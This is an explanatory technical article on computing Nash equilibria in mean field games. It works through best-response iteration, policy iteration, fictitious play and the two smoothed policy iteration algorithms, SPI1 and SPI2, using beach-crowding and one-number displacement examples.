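# Smoothed policy iteration in mean field games: when it reaches a Nash equilibrium and what the coupling must satisfy

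## What is a mean field game, and what is an equilibrium of one?

A mean field game is a mathematical model of a very large population of similar decision-makers, or agents, such as pedestrians in a crowd, drivers on a road network or traders in a market. Each agent responds to how the others are distributed but is too small to affect that distribution noticeably on its own. Solving the game means finding an equilibrium, a way of behaving that produces a distribution of agents in which no single agent would gain by behaving differently. Smoothed policy iteration is an algorithm for finding an equilibrium. *Learning optimal policies in potential Mean Field Games* (Tang and Song, 2022) introduced two forms of it.

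Two groups developed the theory independently in the mid-2000s. In a 2006 note, Lasry and Lions derived the equations from the equilibria of N players as N goes to infinity. In *Mean field games* (2007), they chose the name by analogy with statistical mechanics and applied the idea to economics and finance. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, reached much the same construction from control engineering and named it Nash certainty equivalence. Economists had studied games with a continuum of anonymous players earlier; Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, cite work by Jovanovic and Rosenthal from 1988.

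### From N players to one distribution

Suppose a beach has one bar, and each visitor wants to be near it, walk little and avoid crowds. With N visitors this is an ordinary game, and its usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of behaviour for each visitor such that nobody gains by changing theirs alone. Such an equilibrium is hard to compute when N is large. If the beach has seven spots and a hundred visitors, they can arrange themselves in $7^{100}$ ways, about $3 \times 10^{84}$, and in principle a visitor's best move depends on the arrangement. Counting only how many people stand at each spot still leaves about 1.7 billion cases. In continuous space and time, the game leads to N coupled equations, one per player, each with the positions of all N players among its variables. *The convergence problem in mean field games with local coupling* (Cardaliaguet, 2016) starts from that system.

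If the agents are interchangeable and affect one another only through their empirical distribution (the share of agents at each position), then each agent's own share, 1/N, goes to zero as N grows, so an agent can take the distribution as given. The randomness in the agents' separate movements also averages out, so the share at each position becomes deterministic at each time. This result is related to the law of large numbers and is called propagation of chaos. The evolution of the whole distribution can then be computed in advance from the policy everyone follows, where a policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for each time and state. An agent gains nothing by watching particular neighbours, so a good policy needs only the time and the agent's own position, and a single time-dependent distribution $m(t)$ represents all the opponents.

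### The two equations

In the continuous model of Tang and Song, a representative agent moves about a periodic box, one whose opposite faces join up so that there are no edges to treat separately. The agent's position $X$ follows

$$dX_t = -q_t\,dt + \sqrt{2\sigma}\,dB_t .$$

Here $q$ is the control that the agent chooses (the minus sign is a convention), $B$ is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random jostling, and $\sigma>0$ sets its strength. The agent tries to minimise the expected total cost

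$$J(q;m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \big(L(X_t,q_t) + f[m(t)](X_t)\big)\,dt + g[m(T)](X_T)\right].$$

The function $L$ is the agent's private cost, which covers effort and, on the beach, distance from the bar. The terms $f[m]$ and $g[m]$ form the coupling, the part of the agent's problem that depends on the population. $f[m]$ is the running cost of being at a place while the crowd has distribution $m(t)$, and $g[m]$ is the final cost at the closing time $T$.

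Hold $m$ fixed for a moment. The agent then faces an ordinary control problem, and the tool for it is the value function $u(t,x)$, the expected remaining cost for an agent who is at $x$ at time $t$, here under the best possible policy. Over a short interval $dt$ the agent pays $(L+f)\,dt$ and moves, after which the expected remaining cost is $u + (\partial_t u - q\cdot\nabla u + \sigma\Delta u)\,dt$. Choosing the $q$ that makes the sum smallest, and cancelling $u$ on both sides, gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

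$$-\partial_t u - \sigma\Delta u + H(x,\nabla u) = f[m(t)](x), \qquad u(T,x) = g[m(T)](x),$$

where the Hamiltonian is $H(x,p) = \sup_q \{p\cdot q - L(x,q)\}$. The first term is the rate at which the remaining cost falls as the clock runs. The second accounts for noise: $\Delta u$ compares $u$ at $x$ with its average close by, so jostling hurts an agent whose surroundings are worse than the present spot. The Hamiltonian is the best rate of saving that movement can bring, net of effort, and the right-hand side is the price of the crowd.

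The $q$ that attains the supremum is $H_p(x,\nabla u)$, the derivative of $H$ in its second argument, and this is the optimal policy. If effort costs $|q|^2/2$, for instance, then $H(x,p)=|p|^2/2$ and $q=\nabla u$. The agent heads straight down the slope of the value function, faster where the slope is steeper. When everyone does so, the density of the population obeys the Fokker–Planck equation

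$$\partial_t m - \sigma\Delta m - \mathrm{div}\big(m\,H_p(x,\nabla u)\big) = 0, \qquad m(0,x)=m_0(x).$$

The term $\sigma\Delta m$ describes how noise spreads the crowd out, and the divergence term describes how the crowd moves at the velocity the agents have chosen.

The equation for the value function $u$ is solved backward from a condition at the final time $T$, and the equation for the distribution is solved forward from a condition at time 0. At time 0 the distribution is known, but its evolution depends on $\nabla u$, and $u$ at time 0 includes the cost of every later distribution. At time $T$ the final cost depends on the final distribution, which is not yet known. A single sweep through time therefore cannot compute both, and Tang and Song note that this structure rules out simple time marching. If either unknown is fixed, one sweep computes the other. Most algorithms for these games,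 including smoothed policy iteration, alternate between the two.

### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

A mean field Nash equilibrium is a policy $q$ and a distribution $m$ such that $q$ is optimal against $m$, and $m$ is the distribution that arises when everyone follows $q$. A solution $(u,m)$ of the two equations gives an equilibrium, with $q = H_p(x,\nabla u)$. The definition does not require the outcome to be good for the crowd as a whole. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) separately treats the problem of a planner who minimises everyone's average cost, which is called mean field control.

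A policy that is optimal when the distribution is held fixed is a best response. Computing one means solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which is nonlinear. Two cheaper operations split the work. Policy evaluation computes the value function of a given policy $q$ without optimising anything, by solving

$$-\partial_t u - \sigma\Delta u + q\cdot\nabla u - L(x,q) = f[m(t)](x)$$

with the same final condition. Since $q$ is now a known function, the equation is linear in $u$. The greedy update then picks, at each time and place, the action that maximises $q\cdot\nabla u - L(x,q)$. The result is in general no best response, because $u$ still assumes the old policy for the rest of the day. But if the greedy update leaves a policy unchanged, then $q\cdot\nabla u - L(x,q)$ equals $H(x,\nabla u)$, the linear equation coincides with the nonlinear one, and the policy is a best response to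 $m$ after all.

Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. Write $m^q$ for the distribution that $q$ generates. Then

$$\mathcal{E}(q) = J(q;m^q) - \min_{q'} J(q';m^q),$$

the most that one agent could save by deviating while everyone else keeps to $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium.

A one-shot version of the beach example from Laurière and colleagues illustrates exploitability. Visitors choose a place $a$ between 0 and 1 for their towels, and each wants to minimize a penalty equal to the distance to a stall at $1/2$ plus the logarithm of the density of towels at $a$. If the towels are spread uniformly, the density is 1 everywhere and its logarithm is 0, so the average penalty is the average distance, $1/4$. A single visitor who moved to the stall would have a penalty of 0, so the exploitability is $1/4$. At equilibrium, every occupied place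 must have the same penalty. The density must therefore be proportional to $e^{-|a-1/2|}$, which makes it about 1.27 at the stall and 0.77 at the two ends. The penalty is then about 0.24 everywhere, and no visitor can reduce it by moving.

### Local and nonlocal couplings

The towel cost is a local coupling, of the form $\tilde f(m(t,x))$, because it depends only on the density at one's own place. A nonlocal coupling depends on the population beyond that point, for example on the number of people within ten metres or on the average position of the crowd.

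The difference between local and nonlocal couplings matters because a local coupling can change sharply when people move only a little. If people spread along a one-metre strip crowd into ten centimetres of it, nobody moves more than a metre, but the density there rises tenfold. Tang and Song build their main results on nonlocal couplings that are Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance people must move to turn one crowd into another, so a small displacement of the crowd can change the cost only slightly. Local couplings also pose a problem for a finite crowd, because N points have no density. Cardaliaguet connects the two types by replacing $m$ with its average over a small window, applying the local cost, and averaging again. For any fixed window the resulting coupling is nonlocal and well behaved, and it tends to the local one as the window shrinks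 to zero.

### The beach with finitely many states

Much of the literature on computing equilibria uses discrete states and times. Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench-MFG*, give the beach in that form, after a problem that Perrin and colleagues introduced in 2020. The states are the positions 0 to 6, with the bar at 3. The actions are a step left, no step and a step right ($a=-1,0,1$), and noise may push an agent one position further. They maximise rewards; in terms of costs, an agent at $x$ pays

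$$c_1|a| + c_2|x-3| + \alpha\,m(x)$$

per period, for walking, for distance from the bar and for company.

A finite game in general consists of states $x$, actions $a$, an initial distribution, costs, and transition probabilities $p_t(x'|x,a)$, which in some games depend on $m$ too. A policy $q_t(a|x)$ gives the probability of each action. Two maps then do the work of the two equations. The population map $M$ takes a policy to the distribution it generates, step by step forward in time:

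$$m_{t+1}(x') = \sum_{x}\sum_{a} m_t(x)\,q_t(a|x)\,p_t(x'|x,a).$$

The best-response map $BR$ takes a sequence of distributions to the policies that are optimal against it, found by working backward from the last period. An equilibrium policy $q$ is a fixed point of the composition $BR \circ M$, meaning that $q \in BR(M(q))$. The condition uses "$\in$" because several actions may tie for best, so $BR$ returns a set.

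A one-move version of the beach example shows that ties are essential. There is no noise, and a seventh of the population starts at each position. With $c_1=0.1$, $c_2=1$ and $\alpha=7$, each seventh of the population at a position adds 1 to the cost there. The table compares the outcome when everyone steps toward the bar with the outcome at equilibrium.

| Final position | Crowd if all step in (sevenths) | Cost of ending there | Crowd at equilibrium (sevenths) | Cost of ending there |
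|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the bar) | 3 | 3 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 2 and 4, each | 1 | 2 | 1.37 | 2.37 |
| 1 and 5, each | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.95 |
| 0 and 6, each | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If all step in, a visitor from position 2 has a cost of 3.1, including the walk, and could have stayed at a cost of 2. A visitor who began at the bar has a cost of 3 and could have reduced it to 2.1 by stepping aside. The exploitability is the possible reduction averaged over all starting positions, about 0.47. At equilibrium, the visitors at 1 and 5 all step in and those at the bar stay, while 19 in 30 of the visitors at 2 and 4 step in, as do 19 in 20 of those at the far ends. A visitor at 2 then has a cost of 2.37 either way. No deterministic rule could achieve this, because staying would be better if all the visitors at 2 and 4 went to the bar, and going would be better if none did.

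Guo and Laurière prove that a finite game has at least one equilibrium whenever its transition probabilities and costs vary continuously with the distribution, but it may have more than one. In a variant by Magnino and colleagues with bars at 2 and 4, visitors like company, so the sign of the crowd term flips. When that term dominates, the game has two stationary equilibria (ones in which the distribution no longer changes), one with the population gathered at each bar. Guaranteeing uniqueness requires a further condition, usually a monotone coupling, under which crowding never makes a place more attractive on average.

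### Back to a population of N

The mean field equilibrium assumes infinitely many people, but it is still useful for a real beach, because if all $N$ agents adopt the mean field policy, their policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the $N$-player game. Guo and Laurière prove this for finite games in which the transition probabilities do not depend on the crowd and the costs are continuous in the distribution. For any $\varepsilon>0$, once $N$ is large enough, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to another policy that depends on time and the agent's own state. The beach game meets both conditions. Huang and colleagues earlier proved a continuous-time version in which the crowd may also affect how agents move. They assume bounded and smooth dynamics and costs, and for agents of a single type the possible gain is at most of order $N^{-1/2}$. Under further assumptions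 about how agents influence one another, their result also covers an agent who deviates using a policy that depends on everyone's position.

The converse, that equilibria of the N-player game approach a mean field equilibrium, is harder to prove. Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions proved it for smooth nonlocal couplings under a monotonicity condition, and Cardaliaguet then extended it to couplings that become local as N grows. The extension requires the smoothing window to shrink extremely slowly. In one dimension, the window that the theorem permits has narrowed by only about 3 per cent when N reaches a billion. In discrete games convergence can fail, and Guo and Laurière cite counterexamples by Doncel and colleagues. A large population may therefore have equilibria that do not correspond to any equilibrium of the mean field game, even though the mean field equilibrium is still a good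 approximate equilibrium for that population.

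## Why can repeated best responses or plain policy iteration fail to settle?

An equilibrium policy is a best response to the distribution it generates, so the obvious way to find one is by iteration. Starting from a guess of the population's distribution at every time, each round computes a best response to the current distribution, then the distribution that arises when everyone adopts that response. In the notation of the finite game, a round replaces $m$ by $\Phi(m) = M(BR(m))$, and any fixed point of $\Phi$ is an equilibrium distribution. Guo and Laurière give this loop as the basic algorithm for discrete-time games. Since there can be several best responses to the same distribution, $\Phi$ is a well-defined map only with a rule for choosing among them.

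The usual guarantee for such a loop is that $\Phi$ is a contraction. This means that some number $c<1$ satisfies

$$d(\Phi(m),\Phi(m')) \le c\, d(m,m')$$

for all distributions $m$ and $m'$, where $d$ measures distance. By Banach's fixed-point theorem there is then exactly one fixed point, and after $n$ rounds the distance to it is at most $c^n$ times the initial distance. This is a linear rate of convergence: every round gains the same number of correct digits. The constant $c$ is at most the product of two sensitivities, namely how far the best response moves when the crowd changes and how far the crowd moves when the policy changes. The loop is therefore safe when agents react weakly to one another. *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (2024) credits Guo and colleagues (2019) and Anahtarci and colleagues (2020) with convergence proofs of this kind.

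### A game with one number

A very small game shows what happens when the reactions are strong. Every agent starts at 0 and chooses a displacement $x$, which may be negative. If the mean displacement of the population is $a$, the agent pays

$$\tfrac12 x^2 + \theta\, x\, a .$$

The first term is effort, and the second is a coupling of strength $\theta$. When $\theta$ is positive, going the opposite way from the crowd lowers the second term, and the coupling is monotone. The coupling is not monotone when $\theta$ is negative, because going along with the crowd then lowers that term.

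Setting the derivative $x+\theta a$ to zero gives the best response $x=-\theta a$. At equilibrium $a=-\theta a$, so $a=0$ is the only equilibrium unless $\theta=-1$, in which case every $a$ is an equilibrium. Each round of the loop multiplies the mean by $-\theta$, so the loop is a contraction exactly when $|\theta|<1$.

With $\theta=2$ and a starting mean of $a=1$, repeated best responses give the means 1, −2, 4, −8, and so on. Each agent responds correctly to the previous mean, but all agents make the same correction at once, so the population overshoots. A limit on displacements stops the growth but not the oscillation. With a limit of 5, the means run 1, −2, 4, −5, 5, −5 and then alternate forever. The game is monotone and has a single equilibrium, but repeated best responses do not reach it here. *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* reports that Laurière observed such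 oscillations in linear-quadratic games in 2021. The displacement game is also linear-quadratic, with costs quadratic in the agent's action and position and in the mean.

### Jumps in finite games

In the displacement game, the loop's map is a contraction for small $\theta$. But Cui and Koeppl proved in 2021 that in games with finitely many states and actions, the map is a contraction only if it is constant, meaning that every crowd leads to the same next crowd.

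Repeated best responses can fail to settle because a small change in the distribution can make the best response jump. With a fixed rule for ties, the loop can only choose from a finite list of policies, because there are finitely many times, states and sets of tied actions. The map $\Phi$ therefore has finitely many possible outputs, while its inputs can change gradually from any distribution to any other. A contraction is continuous, and a continuous map cannot jump between isolated outputs as its input changes gradually, so $\Phi$ can be a contraction only if its output never changes.

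This rules out the standard proof of convergence, but the loop may still settle. Because the list of policies is finite, the loop must eventually return to a crowd it has already produced. It then either stays at an equilibrium or repeats a cycle.

Play cycles in the one-move beach game from the previous section, whose equilibrium depends on ties. Suppose that everyone begins by stepping toward the bar and visitors who are equally happy to step left or right split evenly. The table shows the crowd in each round, in sevenths of the population.

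| Round | At the bar (3) | At 2 and 4, each | At 1 and 5, each | At 0 and 6, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |

In round 0 the bar is crowded, so the best response is for its visitors to step aside and for those at 1 and 5 to move up to 2 and 4, which empties the bar. Visitors from 2, 3 and 4 then all choose the bar, and those from the ends take the empty places at 1 and 5. The best response to this crowd is the same as to the first, so from then on the bar alternates between empty and full. One remedy is entropy regularisation, which removes the jumps by making agents randomise smoothly among actions of nearly equal cost, but also shifts the equilibrium a little.

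### Plain policy iteration

The best-response loop has a second drawback in continuous time, which is its price. Every round requires a solution of the nonlinear Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. For a single agent there is a standard way round this, called policy iteration or Howard's algorithm, which dates from the work of Bellman and Howard around 1960. It evaluates the current policy, improves it greedily, and repeats, so that it solves only linear equations. Cacace, Camilli and Goffi (2021), in *A policy iteration method for Mean Field Games*, extended it to a population. From a starting policy $q^{(0)}$, round $n$ has three steps:

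1. Solve the Fokker–Planck equation for the distribution $m^{(n)}$ that the policy $q^{(n)}$ generates.
2. Evaluate the policy against that distribution, which gives the value function $u^{(n)}$.
3. Take as $q^{(n+1)}$ the greedy update under $u^{(n)}$, with speeds limited to $|q|\le R$.

The new policy replaces the old one entirely, and a round takes only one forward and one backward sweep through time.

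For a single agent, this procedure is reliable because the value function never rises anywhere from one round to the next, and the error is roughly squared each round near the solution. Laurière, Song and Tang (2021), in *Policy iteration method for time-dependent Mean Field Games systems with non-separable Hamiltonians*, explain why this steady improvement disappears in a game. Each agent solves an optimisation problem, but the equilibrium is a fixed point, and a policy that improves on the last one against the old crowd may do worse once everybody adopts it.

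The displacement game shows the same thing. Agents move for a time $T$, with running cost $|q|^2/2$ for effort and terminal cost $\theta x a$. The slope of the value function is then $\theta a$ at every time, whichever constant velocity the agents use. Policy evaluation therefore gives the same slope as solving the full control problem, so policy iteration coincides with the best-response loop. Each round multiplies the mean displacement by $-\theta T$, so the method converges if the coupling is weak enough or the horizon short enough that $\theta T<1$, and diverges if $\theta T>1$.

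Both conditions appear in the general theory. Laurière, Song and Tang prove that the update is a contraction when $T$ is small enough, with a linear rate. Their result needs no monotonicity, and it covers games in which the crowd changes the cost of moving. Camilli and Tang (2021), in *Rates of convergence for the policy iteration method for Mean Field Games*, keep the horizon arbitrary and multiply the coupling by a constant $\kappa$. Write $D_n$ for the size of the change in the value function from round $n-1$ to round $n$. Their estimates combine to give

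$$D_{n+1} \le C\,D_n^2 + C'\kappa\, D_n .$$

The squared term comes from the single-agent method. The linear term arises because changing the policy changes the population, which changes everyone's costs. If $\kappa$ is small enough and $D_n$ is already small, the right-hand side is less than a fixed fraction of $D_n$, and the changes shrink at a linear rate. The constants depend on the game and the proof does not give their values, so it provides no usable bound on $\kappa$ for a particular problem.

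Cacace and colleagues state a convergence theorem with neither restriction. They assume a local, continuous and bounded coupling and a convex Hamiltonian, either with bounded optimal speeds or of the form $|p|^\gamma$ with a sufficiently large cap $R$. They conclude that a subsequence of the iterates converges to a solution, and that the whole sequence converges if the coupling is also strictly monotone. In a 2022 review also called *A policy iteration method for Mean Field Games*, Camilli restates the result for strictly monotone couplings, local or nonlocal, and cites the 2021 proof. He adds that a small coupling is necessary only for the linear rate.

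There is reason to doubt that the theorem holds in this generality. The proof uses bounds on the iterates to extract a convergent subsequence, then passes to the limit in the equations. But the policy in round $n$ comes from the value function of round $n-1$, and the proof does not show that successive value functions approach each other. If the method alternated between two crowds, as the best-response loop does on the beach, the even rounds would converge to something that is not an equilibrium.

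A short calculation suggests that this can happen. Cacace and colleagues state the same theorem for the stationary game, in which agents minimise their long-run average cost. Let the agents live on a circle of length 1 with no preferred places, a speed limit, effort $|q|^2/2$ and a local crowd cost $\tilde f(m)$ that increases with density. At the equilibrium the density is 1 everywhere and nobody steers. Start instead from a policy that follows the slope of a small ripple, $u=\delta\cos(2\pi x)$. Agents drift toward its troughs, and noise of strength $\sigma$ spreads them until the density is proportional to $e^{-u/\sigma}$, or about $1-(\delta/\sigma)\cos(2\pi x)$. The troughs are now crowded and expensive. Solving the linear equation for the new value function gives, to first order in $\delta$,

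$$u_{\text{new}} = -\frac{\tilde f'(1)}{4\pi^2\sigma^2}\;\delta\cos(2\pi x).$$

The ripple changes sign every round, and it grows if $\tilde f'(1) > 4\pi^2\sigma^2$. A crowd cost that rises steeply near density 1 and levels off at high density is bounded and strictly monotone and so meets every assumption of the theorem, yet policies that start near the equilibrium move away from it. The theorem therefore seems to need a limit on the steepness of the coupling. Camilli and Tang's linear rate relies on the theorem to ensure that $D_n$ eventually becomes small. Their inequality still gives the rate when $\kappa$ and the first change are both small.

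The paper's numerical tests fall below this threshold. In one dimension they used $\tilde f(m)=m^2$ and $\sigma=0.3$, which puts the threshold for $\tilde f'(1)$ at about 3.55. The actual value is 2, so a ripple shrinks to about 56 per cent of its size each round. This figure is approximate because the test also included preferred places, which make the density uneven. Policy iteration needed 24 or 25 rounds, while Newton's method on the full system needed 5. Newton's method was faster on a grid of 200 points, taking 0.03 seconds against 0.08 for policy iteration, but slower on 10,000 points, taking 619 seconds against 198.

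Cacace and colleagues show that policy iteration is Newton's method with two blocks deleted from the matrix of derivatives. These blocks describe how a change in the crowd alters the costs and how a change in the value function moves the crowd. Deleting them reduces the computation in each round and does little harm when the coupling is weak. When the coupling is strong, keeping them would prevent the overshoot. Saito and Nakamura (2026), in *On the Generalized Conditional Gradient Method for Mean Field Games*, likewise count the need for a small coupling as the main restriction on policy iteration.

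### Averaging the replies

Another way to prevent overshoot is to move only part of the way toward the new response. In the displacement game, let $\bar a_n$ be the current average and give the newest reply, $-\theta\bar a_n$, a weight of $2/(n+2)$:

$$\bar a_{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+2}\,\bar a_n + \frac{2}{n+2}\,(-\theta\,\bar a_n) = \frac{n-2\theta}{n+2}\,\bar a_n .$$

Tang and Song use these weights in smoothed policy iteration. The table compares the averaged loop with the plain one from the same start. Its last two rows give the distance from the equilibrium in a planar version of the game, explained below.

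| Coupling | Method | Round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta=2$ | plain | 1 | −2 | 4 | −8 | 16 | −32 |
| $\theta=2$ | averaged | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $\theta=-0.5$ | plain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| $\theta=-0.5$ | averaged | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| $\theta=-2$ | plain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| $\theta=-2$ | averaged | 1 | 2 | 3.33 | 5 | 7 | 9.33 |
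| quarter turn, $\theta=2$ | plain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| quarter turn, $\theta=2$ | averaged | 1 | 2 | 2.75 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 2.90 |

With $\theta=2$, averaging turns a diverging sequence into one that reaches the equilibrium in five rounds. It reaches 0 exactly because $n-2\theta$ vanishes at $n=4$; for most values of $\theta$ it only approaches 0. The first reply has weight 1, so the averaged loop begins with the same overshoot as the plain one. Later replies have smaller weights, and since they point back toward the equilibrium, small steps in their direction are enough.

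For large $n$ the multiplier is about $1-2(1+\theta)/n$, so the average converges to 0 whenever $\theta>-1$, however strong the aversion to crowds. The plain loop also needs $\theta<1$. If agents like company strongly enough that $\theta<-1$, each reply lies further from 0 than the current average, on the same side, so even a partial step towards it moves the average away from 0. With $\theta=-2$ the average grows like $n^2$, while in the plain loop it doubles at each iteration. If displacements are capped, the average moves to the cap and stays there, because a population at the cap is an equilibrium of the capped game.

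Averaging can slow convergence when the plain loop would have converged anyway. With $\theta=-0.5$ both methods converge, but the plain loop halves the error every round, while the error of the average is $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ rounds. After ten rounds, the error is about 0.001 for the plain loop and 0.09 for the average.

Guo and Laurière describe a simpler form of damping that gives the newest distribution or policy the same weight $\alpha$ in every round. In the displacement game, each round then multiplies the mean by $1-\alpha(1+\theta)$, so the mean converges linearly if $\alpha<2/(1+\theta)$. For $\theta=2$, the weight must be below 2/3. Choosing a constant weight requires knowing the strength of the coupling, whereas weights that decrease toward zero eventually fall below any such limit.

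Best responses can also rotate around the equilibrium. Suppose displacements are vectors in the plane and the coupling becomes $\theta\,x\cdot Ja$, where $J$ rotates the mean displacement $a$ by a quarter turn. The best response is then at right angles to the current mean and $|\theta|$ times as long. On balance, this coupling neither penalizes nor rewards crowding, so it satisfies the monotonicity condition only with equality. It is also not the derivative of any single total cost. With $\theta=2$, the plain loop spirals outward, doubling its distance from 0 each round. The averaged loop also moves outward at first, to a distance of 3.07. By then, best responses from different rounds point in different directions and partly cancel, so the distance falls to 2.90, then 2.65, and is about 0.04 after 100 rounds. An early rise in the error therefore doesn't prove that an averaging method is failing.

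### Fictitious play

Averaging entered mean field games through fictitious play, an older model of how players learn in ordinary games. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo introduced it for potential mean field games in 2017. One can picture the same population playing the game day after day, with each agent choosing a best response to the average of what the crowd has done so far. Saito and Nakamura write out the steps, starting from a guess $\bar m_0$ for the distribution at every time:

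1. Compute the coupling cost $f[\bar m_k]$ and solve the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for the value function $u_k$ of the best response.
2. Solve the Fokker–Planck equation for the distribution $m_k$ that the best response generates.
3. Update the average by $\bar m_{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\bar m_k + \frac{1}{k+1}m_k$.

The initial guess drops out after the first round, and from then on $\bar m_k$ is the plain average of all the distributions computed so far. In the displacement game with $\theta=2$, the averages are 1, −2, 1 and 0. For finite games, *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* credits several groups with proving that the average converges to an equilibrium when the coupling is monotone, without requiring a contraction.

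Fictitious play deals with the overshoot, but step 1 again requires solving a full nonlinear control problem, as in the best-response loop. In practice one solves it by an inner iteration, such as Newton's method or single-agent policy iteration, and each inner step requires a linear solve over all times and places. The early rounds waste much of this work, since they compute an exact best response to an average that is still far from equilibrium. Tang and Song designed smoothed policy iteration to avoid the inner loop. It keeps the averaging and replaces the nonlinear solve with a single policy evaluation.

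## How does smoothed policy iteration work, step by step?

Tang and Song give two versions of the algorithm, SPI1 and SPI2. Both evaluate a policy and then improve it greedily. SPI1 averages policies, while SPI2 averages distributions together with the flows of agents that produce them.

### SPI1: averaging policies

SPI1 starts from a speed cap $R$ and any policy $\bar q^{(0)}$ that respects it. A bar marks an average. Round $n$, counting from 0, has four steps:

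1. Generate the distribution. Solve the Fokker–Planck equation forward in time for the distribution $m^{(n)}$ that arises when everyone follows $\bar q^{(n)}$.
2. Evaluate the averaged policy against that distribution. Solve the linear equation for its value function $u^{(n)}$ backward in time, with running crowd cost $f[m^{(n)}]$ and final cost $g[m^{(n)}(T)]$.
3. Update greedily. At each time and place, let $q^{(n+1)}$ be the action with $|q|\le R$ that maximises $q\cdot\nabla u^{(n)}-L(x,q)$.
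4. Smooth the policy. Give the new greedy policy the weight $\zeta_n=2/(n+2)$ and the old average the rest:
$$\bar q^{(n+1)} = \frac{n\,\bar q^{(n)}+2\,q^{(n+1)}}{n+2}.$$

Plain policy iteration is the same loop with $\zeta_n=1$ in every round. With effort $|q|^2/2$, the greedy update is the gradient $\nabla u^{(n)}$, shortened to length $R$ wherever it is longer. The cap $R$ keeps every greedy policy, and therefore every average, within the same bounds, so the proof can use one set of constants for all rounds. $R$ must exceed the speeds that agents would choose at equilibrium, or the algorithm will solve a game with slower agents.

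Sometimes a safe cap follows from the model. *Learning equilibria in Cournot mean field games of controls* (2024) applies SPI1 to firms that sell from limited stocks at a price that falls as total output rises. Producing at rate $q$ costs $\gamma q+\kappa q^2$, and the price exceeds $\gamma$ by at most a known amount $C_P$. A firm producing faster than $C_P/2\kappa$ would lose money on its last unit, so capping the rate at $C_P/2\kappa$ does not change the equilibrium.

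In the displacement game with horizon $T=1$, SPI1 produces exactly the averaged sequences tabulated in the previous section, because the greedy update there is already a best response. In general, the greedy update is weaker than a best response. Suppose, ignoring the crowd, that an agent at position 0 has two moves, loses 0.1 per step and gains 1 by finishing at position 2. The starting policy is to stay put everywhere. Under that policy an agent who reached position 1 would remain there, so the value function shows no benefit in going to 1. The greedy update therefore changes only the second move, so that an agent at 1 goes on to 2, whereas a best response would change both moves at once. In the next round the value function reflects this change and the greedy first move becomes a step, which enters the average with weight 2/3.

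### The weights

Because $\zeta_0=1$, the first greedy policy replaces the starting guess completely. After that, the average is

$$\bar q^{(n)} = \frac{2}{n(n+1)}\sum_{k=1}^{n} k\,q^{(k)},$$

so the greedy policy from round $k$ has a share proportional to $k$. To check this, suppose the formula holds for $n$. Step 4 multiplies the old average by $n/(n+2)$, which turns the coefficient of $q^{(k)}$ into $2k/((n+1)(n+2))$. The new policy enters with $2/(n+2)$, which equals $2(n+1)/((n+1)(n+2))$ and fits the same pattern. After ten rounds the newest policy has a share of 18 per cent and the oldest less than 2 per cent. This is useful because the earliest policies are replies to crowds that may have been far from equilibrium.

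Tang and Song's proof also works with the weight $1/(n+2)$, which gives equal shares to all the greedy policies and the starting guess. The Cournot paper allows any weight $\beta/(n+\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a positive whole number. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the plain average of the greedy policies, $\beta=2$ gives Tang and Song's weight $2/(n+2)$, and larger values favour recent rounds more. All these weights shrink like a constant divided by $n$. Their sum is infinite, so the average can move as far as it needs to from a bad starting guess. The sum of their squares is finite, which limits the total error from treating each step as small.

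The choice of $\beta$ still affects convergence speed. In the displacement game with $\theta=-0.5$ and an initial mean of 1, the error after ten rounds is 0.18 with $\beta=1$ and 0.09 with $\beta=2$.

### SPI2: averaging distributions and flows

An averaged policy does not, in general, generate the average of the separate policies' distributions. Suppose agents start at position 0 and have two moves. Under policy A they always step right, and under policy B they always stay.

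| Final position | Average of the two outcomes | Outcome of the averaged policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

With the averaged policy, each agent steps with probability 1/2 at each move, and half of the agents end up at position 1, an outcome neither policy would produce alone.

SPI2 avoids this mismatch by averaging the flow $w=mq$, the density multiplied by the policy, along with the density. In terms of the flow, the Fokker–Planck equation is

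$$\partial_t m - \sigma\Delta m - \mathrm{div}\,w = 0,$$

which is linear in the pair $(m,w)$. If several pairs satisfy it with the same initial distribution, so does their weighted average $(\bar m,\bar w)$. Setting $\bar q=\bar w/\bar m$ then turns the equation back into its usual form, with $\bar m$ as the distribution that $\bar q$ generates. The division is safe in the continuous model because noise spreads some agents to every place.

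SPI2 begins with the distribution and flow of some starting policy. Round $n$ has five steps:

1. Recover a policy from the averages, $\bar q^{(n)}=\bar w^{(n)}/\bar m^{(n)}$.
2. Evaluate $\bar q^{(n)}$ against $\bar m^{(n)}$, which gives $u^{(n)}$.
3. Take the greedy update $q^{(n+1)}$ under $u^{(n)}$, with the speed cap $R$.
4. Solve the Fokker–Planck equation for the distribution $m^{(n+1)}$ that $q^{(n+1)}$ generates, and set $w^{(n+1)}=m^{(n+1)}q^{(n+1)}$.
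5. Average both, giving $m^{(n+1)}$ and $w^{(n+1)}$ the weight $\zeta_n$ and the old averages the weight $1-\zeta_n$.

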